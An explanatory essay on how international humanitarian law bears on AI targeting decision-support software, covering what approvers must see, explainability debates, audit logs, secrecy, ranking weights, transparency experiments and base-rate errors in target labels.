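The screen should show the casualty estimate and its assumptions, and leave the judgment of proportionality to a person. "Three civilians expected" means little if the program counted people at noon and the strike is at midnight, when families sleep in the building. A green light marked "proportionate" would be worse, because it would hide how civilian harm was weighed against military advantage. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, argues in Articles of War's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) that the greatest legal risk arises when a commander accepts a recommendation whose proportionality assessment appears already settled.

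Article 51 also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. A program that merges nearby detections into a single "target area" could lead an approver to make this mistake. The approver needs to be able to open the area and see the separate objects and what lies between them.

### Precautions

Article 57 comes closest to specifying what a targeting interface should show. It requires constant care to spare civilians and assigns specific duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack." They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection, and they must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must select the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective advance warning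 if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The word "feasible" limits these duties. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that the word refers to what is feasible given the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time," in the text held by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Ezekannagha lists the American manual's examples of feasible checks, which include reviewing how accurate and reliable the supporting information is, comparing the location with no-strike lists, reviewing approved targets again at reasonable intervals, and gathering more information, for instance with a drone.

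| Rule | What the approver must be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 52) | What is this thought to be, and what would attacking it achieve? |
| Verification (Article 57) | On what evidence? How old is it, and who last checked it? |
| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | What speaks against the label? |
| Special protection (Article 57) | Is this on a no-strike list, and how current is the list? |
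| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Who and what else is there, and how was that estimated? |
| Choice of means and target (Article 57) | What less harmful weapon, time or target would do? |
| Cancellation (Article 57) | What has changed since someone approved this? |

Only some of these questions are about the program's reasoning. Others, such as how old an image is or how many people are next door, are about facts in the world, which a screen can show regardless of how the program works.

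### The reasonable commander

The legal standard for a commander's answers is what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, regardless of later discoveries. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The American manual likewise requires decisions in good faith, based on the information available.

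This standard protects a commander who made an honest mistake, but it depends on what information counts as available. An image that once took an analyst hours to find may now be one click away. Ezekannagha argues that good faith includes a duty to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable, so better tools raise the standard of care. Geairon (2026) makes a similar point about foreseeability in *Deciding under algorithms*, arguing that decision support leaves the rules on attacks unchanged but changes what commanders can anticipate, compare and justify beforehand.

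The time available also matters. Ezekannagha contrasts returning fire at artillery that is shelling friendly troops with planning a strike against artillery that has not yet fired. The law accepts fewer checks in the first case because fewer are feasible. A designer could reflect this by putting the most important evidence on the first screen and the rest on later screens. But lack of time does not excuse a staff that has an hour to decide and reads only the first screen.

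### The case for an explanation duty

The articles on attacks do not mention explanations, so any legal duty to explain a program's output must follow from the other duties. Sullivan argues that it does, taking the three sets of rules in turn.

On distinction, Sullivan concedes that software may well outperform people at recognizing tanks and uniformed troops. The difficulty is with civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The US Navy's handbook on the law of war says that international law does not define direct participation, and that combatants must make "an honest determination" from all the relevant available facts. Sullivan doubts that commanders can base this determination on facts they do not know. On proportionality, a commander who cannot see how a program weighed harm against advantage has lost control of the assessment, perhaps without knowing it. On precautions, verifying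 a target is difficult without knowing what information made it a target and how the program weighed that information.

These premises prove that someone who approves a strike needs the facts behind the proposal, but not that they need to know how the program arrived at it. Suppose the program labels a truck a rocket launcher, and the approver sends a drone and watches soldiers load rockets onto the truck. The approver has verified the target, even if the program flagged the truck because of the color of its tires.

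Sullivan's argument is stronger when the approver cannot verify a target by sight. If a program infers that a man is a militant from his phone contacts, a drone overhead may show only a man crossing a street. The inference is then most of the case against him, and the approver can assess it only by learning which contacts it rests on and what innocent reason he might have had for them, such as repairing the militia's cars. An approver who knows nothing about the basis for the inference cannot plausibly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target, unless other evidence supports the inference.

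The ICRC starts from the premise that legal obligations apply to people, not machines. People must therefore judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. They may use software to support it but not to replace it. The ICRC recommends interfaces that let users challenge an output and understand how the inputs produced it, how much weight the underlying data carried, and how current those data are.

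The ICRC words this recommendation as something developers "should" do. It is stricter about autonomous weapons, arguing that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, they lack control over its effects, which makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. It would like a new treaty to prohibit such weapons expressly. With decision support, a person can still check the target by other means before an attack, so this argument does not directly apply. The ICRC's submission is a strong authority on good design, but it does not show that existing law requires reasons for every recommendation a system makes.

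In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers take a middle position. They find that the law of armed conflict does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a fully opaque system could still violate that law. This seems to be a correct reading of the Protocol, which prohibits attacks without adequate verification but lets armed forces decide how to verify.

### The case against

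Commanders have long relied on sources they cannot fully explain. A radar operator does not need to know how the signal processor filters out birds, and a commander may act on a report from an informant whose name the intelligence staff will not reveal. Voss's *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* describes how decision-makers depend on intelligence for three legal questions: whether a target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions to take. If the law allows commanders to rely on these sources, it is hard to see why it would hold software to a stricter standard.

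The philosopher Nathan Wood develops the most detailed version of this argument in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), where he compares opaque AI to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave and when it might not. An animal psychologist might understand the dog's motives better than the handler does but be worse at predicting its behavior. Wood concludes that users mainly need predictable systems and long experience with them, while explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair those systems.

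He also sees practical dangers in explanations. A short one may leave out the factor that caused the program's error, and a full one may take longer to read than combat allows. An armed force might assume that anyone can operate a system that provides explanations, and cut the training that teaches people to spot its mistakes.

Wood's premises prove that the law does not require users to understand a tool's inner workings, but not that the output alone is enough. An officer who acts on an informant's tip will usually ask when the informant saw the weapons, whether earlier tips were correct, and whether the informant has a grudge against the family in the house. The officer can ask these questions without knowing how the informant's brain works, and an approver could ask similar ones about a program.

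The dog comparison also fits weapons better than decision support. A handler has to predict what an assault dog will do, while an approver has to judge whether a claim about a truck is true. A dog trained to find explosives is a closer comparison. It cannot explain why it sat down beside a suitcase, but the police treat its sitting down as a reason to search the suitcase.

A good record can also mislead if it comes from different conditions. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of rocket launchers and mislabels 1 percent of ordinary trucks as launchers. In a district with 10 launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks, it would correctly label 9 launchers and mislabel 20 trucks. Only 9 of its 29 launcher labels, or about 31 percent, would be right. Someone who relies on the model's record instead of its reasons needs to know how often the label is right in similar districts.

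A source that is reliable on average can still be wrong in a particular case, especially if the enemy is trying to make it fail. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank whose usually reliable data feed warns of civilians in front of a building. The enemy has faked the warning, but civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is true, and the feed's record seems to justify it, yet she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone who knows a thing would not have believed it if it were false. An approver can apply this test to a proposed target, such as a truck thought to be carrying weapons, by asking whether the evidence would look any different if the truck were carrying drainpipes.

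Both sides could accept a narrower duty than Sullivan's. Under it, the approver must have enough information to verify the target, and those who field the program must know how well it works where they use it. Ezekannagha thinks good faith already requires commanders to become familiar with how their systems work. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, responding to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, argues that the duty to verify includes measures to ensure a system's accuracy and reliability. Neither of these duties requires a reason with every label. Reasons become legally necessary when the approver has no other adequate way to check the target, which is more likely for people than for tanks.

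### Whether weapons reviews cover decision support

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to examine any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review takes place while a state is studying, developing, buying or adopting the weapon, so the state has a chance to reject a bad interface before anyone relies on it.

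The article does not mention software. The ICRC counts AI built into a weapon as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare. It concludes that states must review decision support that forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which forces are expected to use one. It asks states to consider reviewing other software involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as a matter of policy or good practice.

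The ICRC's reading is sensible, but the text of Article 36 does not require it, and the United States is not bound by that article in any case. A "method of warfare" can be read as a way of fighting, which is how Article 54 uses the phrase when it prohibits starving civilians "as a method of warfare", and a ranked list of targets seems to be a different kind of thing. This objection works for a program that only displays a map. It is weaker for a program that proposes targets and matches each with a weapon, because a unit organized around such a program does fight differently.

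Applied mechanically, the review would also be too easy to pass, because almost any recommendation program can be used lawfully by someone who checks everything it proposes. A reviewer would learn more by asking whether ordinary users, working at the planned pace with the actual screen, can carry out the verification that Article 57 requires. The ICRC supports this approach, since it wants reviews to consider automation bias and other user habits. It also wants a new review whenever a change to the software alters its function or effects, which could be burdensome for frequently retrained models.

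Devitt wrote partly to make such reviews more systematic. In her example, a drone normally identifies targets through its own cameras, a human operator and separate intelligence. If jamming leaves it with only the cameras, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. A reviewer of decision support could cut off one source at a time and see whether the screen warns the approver that the case has weakened.

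### Different people need different explanations

The operator needs quick answers about one target, in a form that makes the evidence easy to check. General facts about the model belong mostly in the operator's training, except when they affect the case at hand. For example, if the model does badly in snow and it is snowing, the operator should see a warning next to the label.

A commander who delegates decisions also needs to know when the staff can rely on the program. The ICRC recommends that developers record the limits of their testing and make them available to users, including whether they tested the system only in simulation. Commanders also need to know which decisions their subordinates, rather than the program, are making. Ezekannagha argues that if operators cannot edit or override the program's fire commands, the program is in effect making the legal determination, even though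 a person formally authorizes the strike.

Coalitions make it harder to give people the explanation they need. In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, a recommendation arrives at 2:47 a.m. from a model supplied by a partner country. The Australian who has to act on it has never met the partner's intelligence staff, who spent 16 hours building a picture of the target's daily movements. An explanation of the model would be of limited use to this person, who mainly needs to know what the analysts saw, what they inferred, and how to reach one of them.

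Legal advisers need to see the rules and assumptions built into the software, including the casualty model, the no-strike list and any limits taken from the rules of engagement. A small change to one of these could affect thousands of recommendations, so Ezekannagha wants units to specify who may approve each kind of change. The law professor Ashley Deeks, who wrote Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, would involve government lawyers earlier, when officials decide whether to use machine learning for a task and which data it should use.

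Investigators and operators need answers to different questions about the same decision. Nasu (2025) distinguishes operational application of the law, in which forces build it into training, supervision and combat decisions, from adjudicative application, in which outsiders evaluate an operation. An operator wants to know whether the truck is a launcher, while an investigator may already know that it was not and has to find out whether it was reasonable to believe that it was.

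### What investigators need recorded

Because the law judges commanders on the information available at the time, an investigator has to reconstruct that information. Running the program again months later will not do it if engineers have retrained the model or someone has updated the map. The system therefore needs to save, for each proposed target:

- the version of the model and its settings, including the no-strike list then in force
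- the images, reports and other inputs, with their sources and dates
- the full output, including its confidence and any alternatives it ranked lower
- the screen as the approver saw it, with the map layers that were on or off
- what the approver opened, what was available but stayed closed, and how long the decision took
- who accepted the proposal, what they changed, and on whose authority

The record of what the approver did not open may be the most revealing. If a report that the building was a clinic was one click away, the investigator has to ask whether a reasonable commander would have opened it. If the report was in another agency's database, the fault may lie with whoever designed the system. The time taken to approve is harder to interpret. Four seconds strongly suggests that nobody checked much, but an approver who took ten minutes may have spent them on something else.

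Such records can also protect soldiers. An operator who looked at three sources and found nothing wrong would have evidence of good faith. But operators who know that the system logs every click may open files just to create a good record, so investigators should compare the log with interviews.

The law does not ensure that all this evidence exists. Ezekannagha notes that the law imposes no general obligation to assess the damage after every attack, so a force may never learn that it hit the wrong truck. The ICRC recommends reviewing, after operations, how reliable the program's output was and how users responded to it. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that governments at a 2026 conference in A Coruña, Spain, considered a recommendation to document decisions so that accountability remains traceable, but only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the conference's list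 of recommendations.

### Secrecy

A complete record is of little use to outside investigators who cannot see it. Deeks calls this problem the "double black box". The inner box is the AI, whose workings even its programmers may not understand. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps Congress, the courts and the public from seeing how officials reach decisions. A better explanation on the operator's screen makes the AI easier to understand only for people who already have clearance, and it leaves the secrecy in place.

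There are often good reasons for the secrecy. Sullivan, who wants more explainable systems, accepts that details of how military targeting software works should remain classified, since an enemy who knew what a model looks for could hide from it. But secrecy also conceals mistakes. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, her review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) explains that members of Congress may not learn what part an autonomous system played in killing civilians, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers have clearance but can still struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it.

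Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, with reporting requirements modeled on those for covert action. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the model fits well. A covert operation is a distinct event that officials can report, whereas targeting software may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs matter. It could reasonably require a report when a strike kills civilians after a program proposed the target. Officials could then give the saved record to committee staff with security clearances without making it public.

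The public would get less detail, but it could still learn whether a program was involved in a strike, what kind of task it performed, and whether the military investigated. Even this information is rarely available. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it difficult, without privileged access, to establish what role decision support had played in any particular use of force. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that a US strike in Iraq in 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It describes him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike officially acknowledged to have used AI-assisted targeting. The Independent, a British newspaper, and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified him.

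Patel thinks governments could release more than they usually admit they can. She points to the secret US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required officials to review the court's most important opinions for declassification, and the published versions, though partly blacked out, have shown the public how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the rules.

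## Explaining a choice among several options

An operator who picks from a list needs to know how the options differ. Suppose a program ranks a large bomb above a small missile for destroying a rocket launcher parked beside a house. The launcher's location and importance are the same for both options, so the explanation has to come from differences between the weapons, such as the bomb's better chance of destroying the launcher and the missile's smaller blast. Philosophers call an answer to "why this option rather than that one?" a contrastive explanation.

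### Why this rather than that

According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a journalist asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The philosopher Alan Garfinkel pointed out that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

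Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews the philosophical and psychological research on such questions. Miller calls the event that needs explaining the "fact" and the alternative that someone expected the "foil", which people often leave unstated. An operator who asks "Why the bomb?" may be comparing it with using the missile, waiting until tonight to use the same bomb, or not attacking at all. A screen that always compares the top two options will often fail to answer the operator's question, so the operator should be able to select any two options and see how they differ.

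Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain "why" questions, because the answer only has to give the difference between two cases. *Explainable AI* (2017) presents this as an opportunity for AI developers, who can give a complete answer without knowing every cause.

This shortcut is risky in targeting. Choosing either the bomb or the missile depends on the assumption that the truck is a rocket launcher. Since the assumption favors neither weapon, a comparison between them would leave it out, and an operator who studied the comparison carefully could still destroy a truck full of drainpipes. The screen should therefore show, above the comparison, the assumptions that all the options share.

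The list should also include "wait" and "do not strike". The shared assumption matters again when the operator compares a weapon with either one, because attacking a truck full of drainpipes is much worse than leaving it alone. The two need separate entries. Waiting keeps the drone overhead and the decision open, but the launcher may fire or drive away in the meantime. Deciding not to strike frees the drone for other work. If the list contains only weapons, its designer has already decided that there will be an attack, and the operator only chooses how.

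Some philosophers reject the idea that explanations are contrastive. Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" The dispute matters little when explaining a ranked list. The program puts the bomb above the missile by comparing their scores, so that comparison explains both why the bomb is first and why the missile is not.

### The value judgment inside a ranking

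Suppose the program gives each option two scores between 0 and 1, one for military value and one for expected harm to civilians.

| Option | Value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: large bomb | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: small missile | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0 |

To rank the options, the program needs a single number for each. A simple method is to calculate value minus *k* times harm, where *k* is the weight given to harm. If *k* is 0.5, the bomb scores 0.55, the missile 0.50 and waiting 0.30, so the bomb ranks first. If *k* is 1, the missile ranks first with 0.40, against 0.30 for each of the others, and if *k* is 2, waiting ranks first.

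The bomb has 0.2 more value than the missile and 0.3 more harm, so it ranks first when *k* is below about 0.67 (0.2/0.3). The missile has 0.3 more value than waiting and 0.2 more harm, so it ranks above waiting until *k* reaches 1.5. The bomb ranks below waiting once *k* exceeds 1.

| Weight on harm (*k*) | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Bomb, missile, wait |
| 0.67 to 1 | Missile, bomb, wait |
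| 1 to 1.5 | Missile, wait, bomb |
| Above 1.5 | Wait, missile, bomb |

The parameter *k* represents how much military value would justify a given amount of harm. No sensor can measure it, so somebody has to choose it, perhaps a commander or a programmer who needed a default setting. An operator who sees only "1. Bomb, 2. Missile, 3. Wait" cannot tell that the order depends on this choice. A better screen would add, "The bomb leads only if *k* is below 0.67. Current setting: 0.5." An operator who thinks the setting gives too little weight to harm could then see that a modest increase would put the missile first.

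The estimates have turning points too. If *k* is 0.8 and the bomb's expected harm is 0.5, the missile scores 0.44 and the bomb 0.40. The bomb would score higher if its expected harm were below 0.45. If that estimate depends mainly on how many people are in the house, the operator knows to check the number with the drone before choosing.

A weighted score can also hide a reasonable compromise. Imagine a medium-sized bomb with a value of 0.65 and an expected harm of 0.3. It is more effective than the missile and less harmful than the large bomb, and a commander might well prefer it. Yet no value of *k* ranks it first, because it beats the large bomb only when *k* is above 0.75 and the missile only when *k* is below 0.5. A program that displayed only the top-scoring option would never show it. The list should keep every option that no other matches or beats on both value and harm. It can drop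 the rest, such as a weapon with a value of 0.5 and a harm of 0.4, which is worse than the missile on both and would mainly make the missile look good.

The law's proportionality rule applies to each attack on its own, while a ranking only compares the options with one another, so the top option can still be unlawful, for instance if every weapon on the list would cause excessive harm. A weighted sum also lets enough value outweigh any problem, but no amount of value makes it lawful to attack a house that is not a military objective. People therefore have to rule out unlawful options separately, whatever their scores. They also have to decide whether the bomb and the missile offer a similar enough advantage that the duty to minimize civilian harm requires the missile, because a difference of 0.2 on the program's scale is not enough to determine that.

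### Three levels of transparency

Several military experiments have tested what to show beside a recommendation. Many follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. "Agent" here means the program that gives the advice. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defense research agency, traces the model to the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and project what will happen next. Chen's model has three corresponding levels of information about the program:

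- **Level 1, aims and actions:** its current goal, its status and what it proposes to do
- **Level 2, reasoning:** the constraints, risks and trade-offs between alternatives behind the proposal
- **Level 3, projection:** the results it expects, how likely they are, and how uncertain the prediction is

For the launcher, level 1 might be "bomb recommended". Level 2 would include the scores and the weight given to harm, and level 3 the chance of destroying the launcher and the uncertainty about who is in the house. A contrastive explanation mostly uses levels 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, though Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

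In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each simulated mission, a program recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Every participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, because the program lacked outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

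The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the program's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, with faded graphics and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." The results below come from Bhaskara's review. Correct acceptance is the share of good recommendations that participants accepted, and correct rejection is the share of bad ones that they turned down. The figures for the simplest display are calculated from the improvements Bhaskara reports.

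| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Weighting these rates by the number of good and bad recommendations gives overall accuracy of about 68, 80 and 86 percent. People who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5 percent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Neither response time nor workload increased with the fuller displays.

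The statements about uncertainty barely affected acceptance but raised correct rejection by 14 percentage points. Perhaps they reminded participants that the program had incomplete information, which caused its mistakes. A general confidence rating may not have the same effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a later study of a similar task, found that fuller explanations made people more accurate but confidence ratings did not.

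The experiment's setup favored explanations in two ways. The explanations on the screen were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The program was also wrong three times in eight, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, unlike a program that is wrong once in a hundred times.

### Later experiments

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) continued this research with a base-defense task. In the group's second experiment, the displays added expected results and uncertainty in separate steps. The fullest display also stated the program's assumptions, for example that a search would find a missing man quickly. Participants chose most accurately with this display, but they took longer than with the display that showed only the program's reasoning, and they rated the fullest display the least usable.

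Adding detail to an explanation can also make it less useful. In an experiment that Bhaskara describes, people guiding a convoy received advice to change route. When the program gave a reason, dense fog in the area, they accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. The researchers thought this was because people couldn't tell whether an hour-old report made the advice better or worse. Targeting operators still need to know how old the evidence is, so the screen could show the age along with what it means for the choice, for example that fog in this valley usually clears within an hour.

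Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of similar experiments with Australia's defense research agency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students chose between two vehicles with advice that was right 80 percent of the time. A fuller explanation raised the rate at which they accepted correct advice from 88 to 92 percent, but it did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. It mostly made them more inclined to agree. When the researchers pooled their experiments, however, fuller explanations made people faster and more accurate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, which found a large gain in accuracy along with greater dependence on the program. Greater dependence helps when the advice is right, but in targeting, accepting wrong advice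 may kill someone.

Most of the participants in this research were not soldiers. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found that agent transparency was generally beneficial. Twelve of the experiments used people without expertise in the task, typically students or members of the public.

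A larger problem for targeting is that the plan-selection tasks had correct answers. The Australian students could read the weights on the screen, for example 45 percent for travel time, 45 percent for how easily others could spot the vehicle, and 10 percent for fuel, and had to find the vehicle that scored best. Nobody asked them whether fuel should count for more than 10 percent. These experiments are good evidence that showing a program's reasoning can help people catch its factual mistakes, but they do not test whether showing the turning points in a ranking helps a commander make a better judgment about harm.

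### How order and layout steer the choice

The same evidence can lead to different decisions depending on how the screen presents it. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, imagine a large, slow aircraft on what looks like a hostile approach. Its transponder identifies it as civilian, but the enemy is known to fake such signals, and there is little time to decide. They describe four things the system could do:

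- declare the aircraft hostile and lock a weapon onto it
- declare it friendly and open a radio channel to warn it
- offer a ranked list of recommendations
- display the raw information

Either declaration pushes the operator toward an action before they have weighed anything. Raw information leaves the judgment to the operator but may take too long to read. Feldman and colleagues distrust the ranked list, though it seems a sensible compromise. They argue that if the correct option is usually at the top, people will study the list the first few times and then just pick the top option, especially under time pressure. Sharkey has the same worry. The prediction is plausible, but Feldman and colleagues did not test it.

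They suggest having "mentors", people the operator knows, train the system during a deployment, so that the operator can trace a ranking back to whoever taught it. This could help if, for example, the operator knows that a certain mentor is quick to suspect airliners. But it would not explain why a particular aircraft ranked as hostile, and seeing a respected colleague's name might make the operator less likely to look further.

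The vehicle experiments did not test the effect of list order by itself. In Tatasciore and colleagues' study, the recommended vehicle was always called Plan A and its bars were always on the left of the graph, so the study cannot separate the effect of position from that of the advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it compared choices with and without a recommendation. Each of its 142 students did 60 missions with one of the two vehicles enlarged and outlined in yellow, and 60 with neither highlighted. The highlighted vehicle was the right one 82.5 percent of the time.

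Highlighting helped overall. With a recommendation, students chose correctly on 89 percent of missions, compared with 85 percent without one, and were about a second faster. They were slightly worse at noticing errors in the information on the screen (93 percent versus 94). Extra information about the vehicles improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. These results are a reason not to simply remove the program's advice. But the advice was right on many of the missions, so a small overall gain could hide worse performance on those where it was wrong.

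Designers can reduce the pull of the top position without hiding the program's view:

- **Sort by something visible.** The operator could order the list by expected harm or time to strike, and change the order with a click. Any order favors something, but this one is easy to understand.
- **Show near-ties as ties.** If *k* is 0.65, the bomb in the earlier example beats the missile by 0.475 to 0.470. Numbering them 1 and 2 makes a trivial lead look like a real one.
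- **Ask for the operator's choice first.** The program would reveal its ranking only after the operator had picked an option.

Asking the operator to choose first helps with explanation because it reveals the operator's foil. If the operator picks the missile and the program recommends the bomb, the screen can immediately show the differences between them. Agreement also means more, because the operator reached the same answer independently. But asking first takes time, and most tests of making people think first come from civilian tasks. Reminding people to be careful may not be enough. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another vehicle experiment, telling people to take their time and check the display carefully did not make them more accurate.

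The main differences should also be visible without a click. When Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose whether to see the fuller explanation, the students opened it on only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in another. Students in the first experiment opened it more often on missions they considered difficult, but 12 of the 73 never opened it. An operator who wrongly thinks a case is easy may not open the explanation that would reveal the mistake.

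### Choosing among whole plans

Comparing two weapons involves a few numbers, while comparing two battle plans involves routes, units and timing. Military planners call such a plan a course of action, and researchers are working on software that writes them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design that covers each stage of planning. It reports that several countries are developing similar systems, but that secrecy makes it hard to judge how advanced they are.

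*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that software can support decisions during a ground battle. In some scenarios, the software finishes a full analysis fast enough for commanders. In others, the paper suggests showing plans as the search finds them, using an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any point and return the best result so far. The order of the options then depends partly on where the search began, and a commander may choose an early plan just before the program finds a better one. The screen should at least show whether the search is still running and how much the latest plans improve on earlier ones.

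The paper leaves open how to group the results, how to display them, and how the commander and the software should interact. Grouping is important for a contrastive explanation. Suppose the program produces ten plans that attack from the north at slightly different times, followed by one that attacks from the south. A ranked list would show all ten versions of the northern attack before the southern one, making the main choice hard to see. A better screen would first explain the differences between attacking from the north, attacking from the south and waiting, and leave the exact timing for later. The vehicle experiments offer little guidance for designing such a screen, because their participants chose between only two options at a time.

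## Explaining one proposed target to the person who approves it

An approver sees one proposed target, with no second option to compare it to, as there was with the bomb and the missile. The alternative is that the proposal is wrong. An approver who asks "Why is this a rocket launcher?" usually means "Why is this a launcher rather than a truck full of drainpipes?"

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her view that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. A better screen can provide information and make a recommendation easier to challenge, but only commanders can give that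 person more time.

### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the program proposes the truck as a target. A screen that made the proposal easy to judge would show six kinds of information.

| Information | Example for the truck | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Six long tubes on the truck bed | The label depends on one weak clue |
| Evidence against | The same truck unloaded pipes at a building site on Tuesday | The truck is civilian |
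| Provenance | One drone image, and one report by an analyst who saw only that image | Two sources are really one |
| Age | Image 40 minutes old; nearby "ammunition store" last confirmed three years ago | The facts have changed |
| Calibrated confidence | About 1 in 4 proposals like this one prove correct | The label sounds surer than it is |
| What nobody checked | No one has looked inside the house next door | A blank looks like an all-clear |

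Evidence against a target takes the most work to provide. A program trained to find launchers looks for signs of launchers, so engineers have to build a separate search for signs of anything else. That search could compare the location with maps of schools and clinics, and retrieve older images and analysts' notes on the location. The program could also show its second-best label and what in the image fits that label better than the first.

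Provenance means where a piece of evidence came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it. Each claim in a target's file needs its own date, because the file may carry today's date after a clerk corrects a spelling mistake, even if nobody has looked at the building for years. The approver needs the date of the latest evidence that the building is still a command post, which can be much older than the latest photograph of its roof.

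The screen also has to distinguish "no civilians seen in 30 minutes of video" from "nobody looked", because both can leave the same empty space on a map and only the first is evidence that civilians are absent.

The approver then needs three buttons that take equal effort: approve, refuse, and ask for more information. If refusing requires a written justification and approving takes one click, tired people will approve more. The third button should send a specific request, such as another drone pass, to someone who can carry it out. The target should stay unapproved until the answer arrives, and an expired timer should never count as approval. An approver who refuses could pick a reason from a short list, so engineers could see which mistakes recur.

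Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain a system add complexity, which can weaken human control. A sensible first screen would show the strongest evidence for and against the target, the oldest fact the case depends on, and the most important thing nobody has checked.

### What "90 percent accurate" hides

Approvers often see an accuracy figure next to a label. Even when that figure is high, most target labels can be wrong if true targets are rare, as in the district with 10 launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks. Suppose a program examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 2 percent are true targets, and flags 90 percent of the true targets and 5 percent of the rest. It classifies about 95 percent of the vehicles correctly, but 490 of the 670 it flags are not targets.

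| | True targets | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged vehicles are true targets, or about 27 percent. The general formula, with *b* for the share of candidates that are true targets (the base rate), *h* for the share of true targets that the program flags, and *f* for the share of others that it flags, is:

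chance that a flagged candidate is a true target = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049).

A supplier could honestly call this program 90 percent accurate, because it finds 90 percent of the true targets. The supplier could also claim 95 percent, because the program sorts 9,490 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent on that measure. Neither figure is the chance that the vehicle on the screen is a target, though an approver will probably read it that way.

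A flagged vehicle is about 13 times as likely to be a target as one picked at random, so it should be examined more closely. The flag is far from enough reason to fire, though, because nearly three out of four flagged vehicles are not targets.

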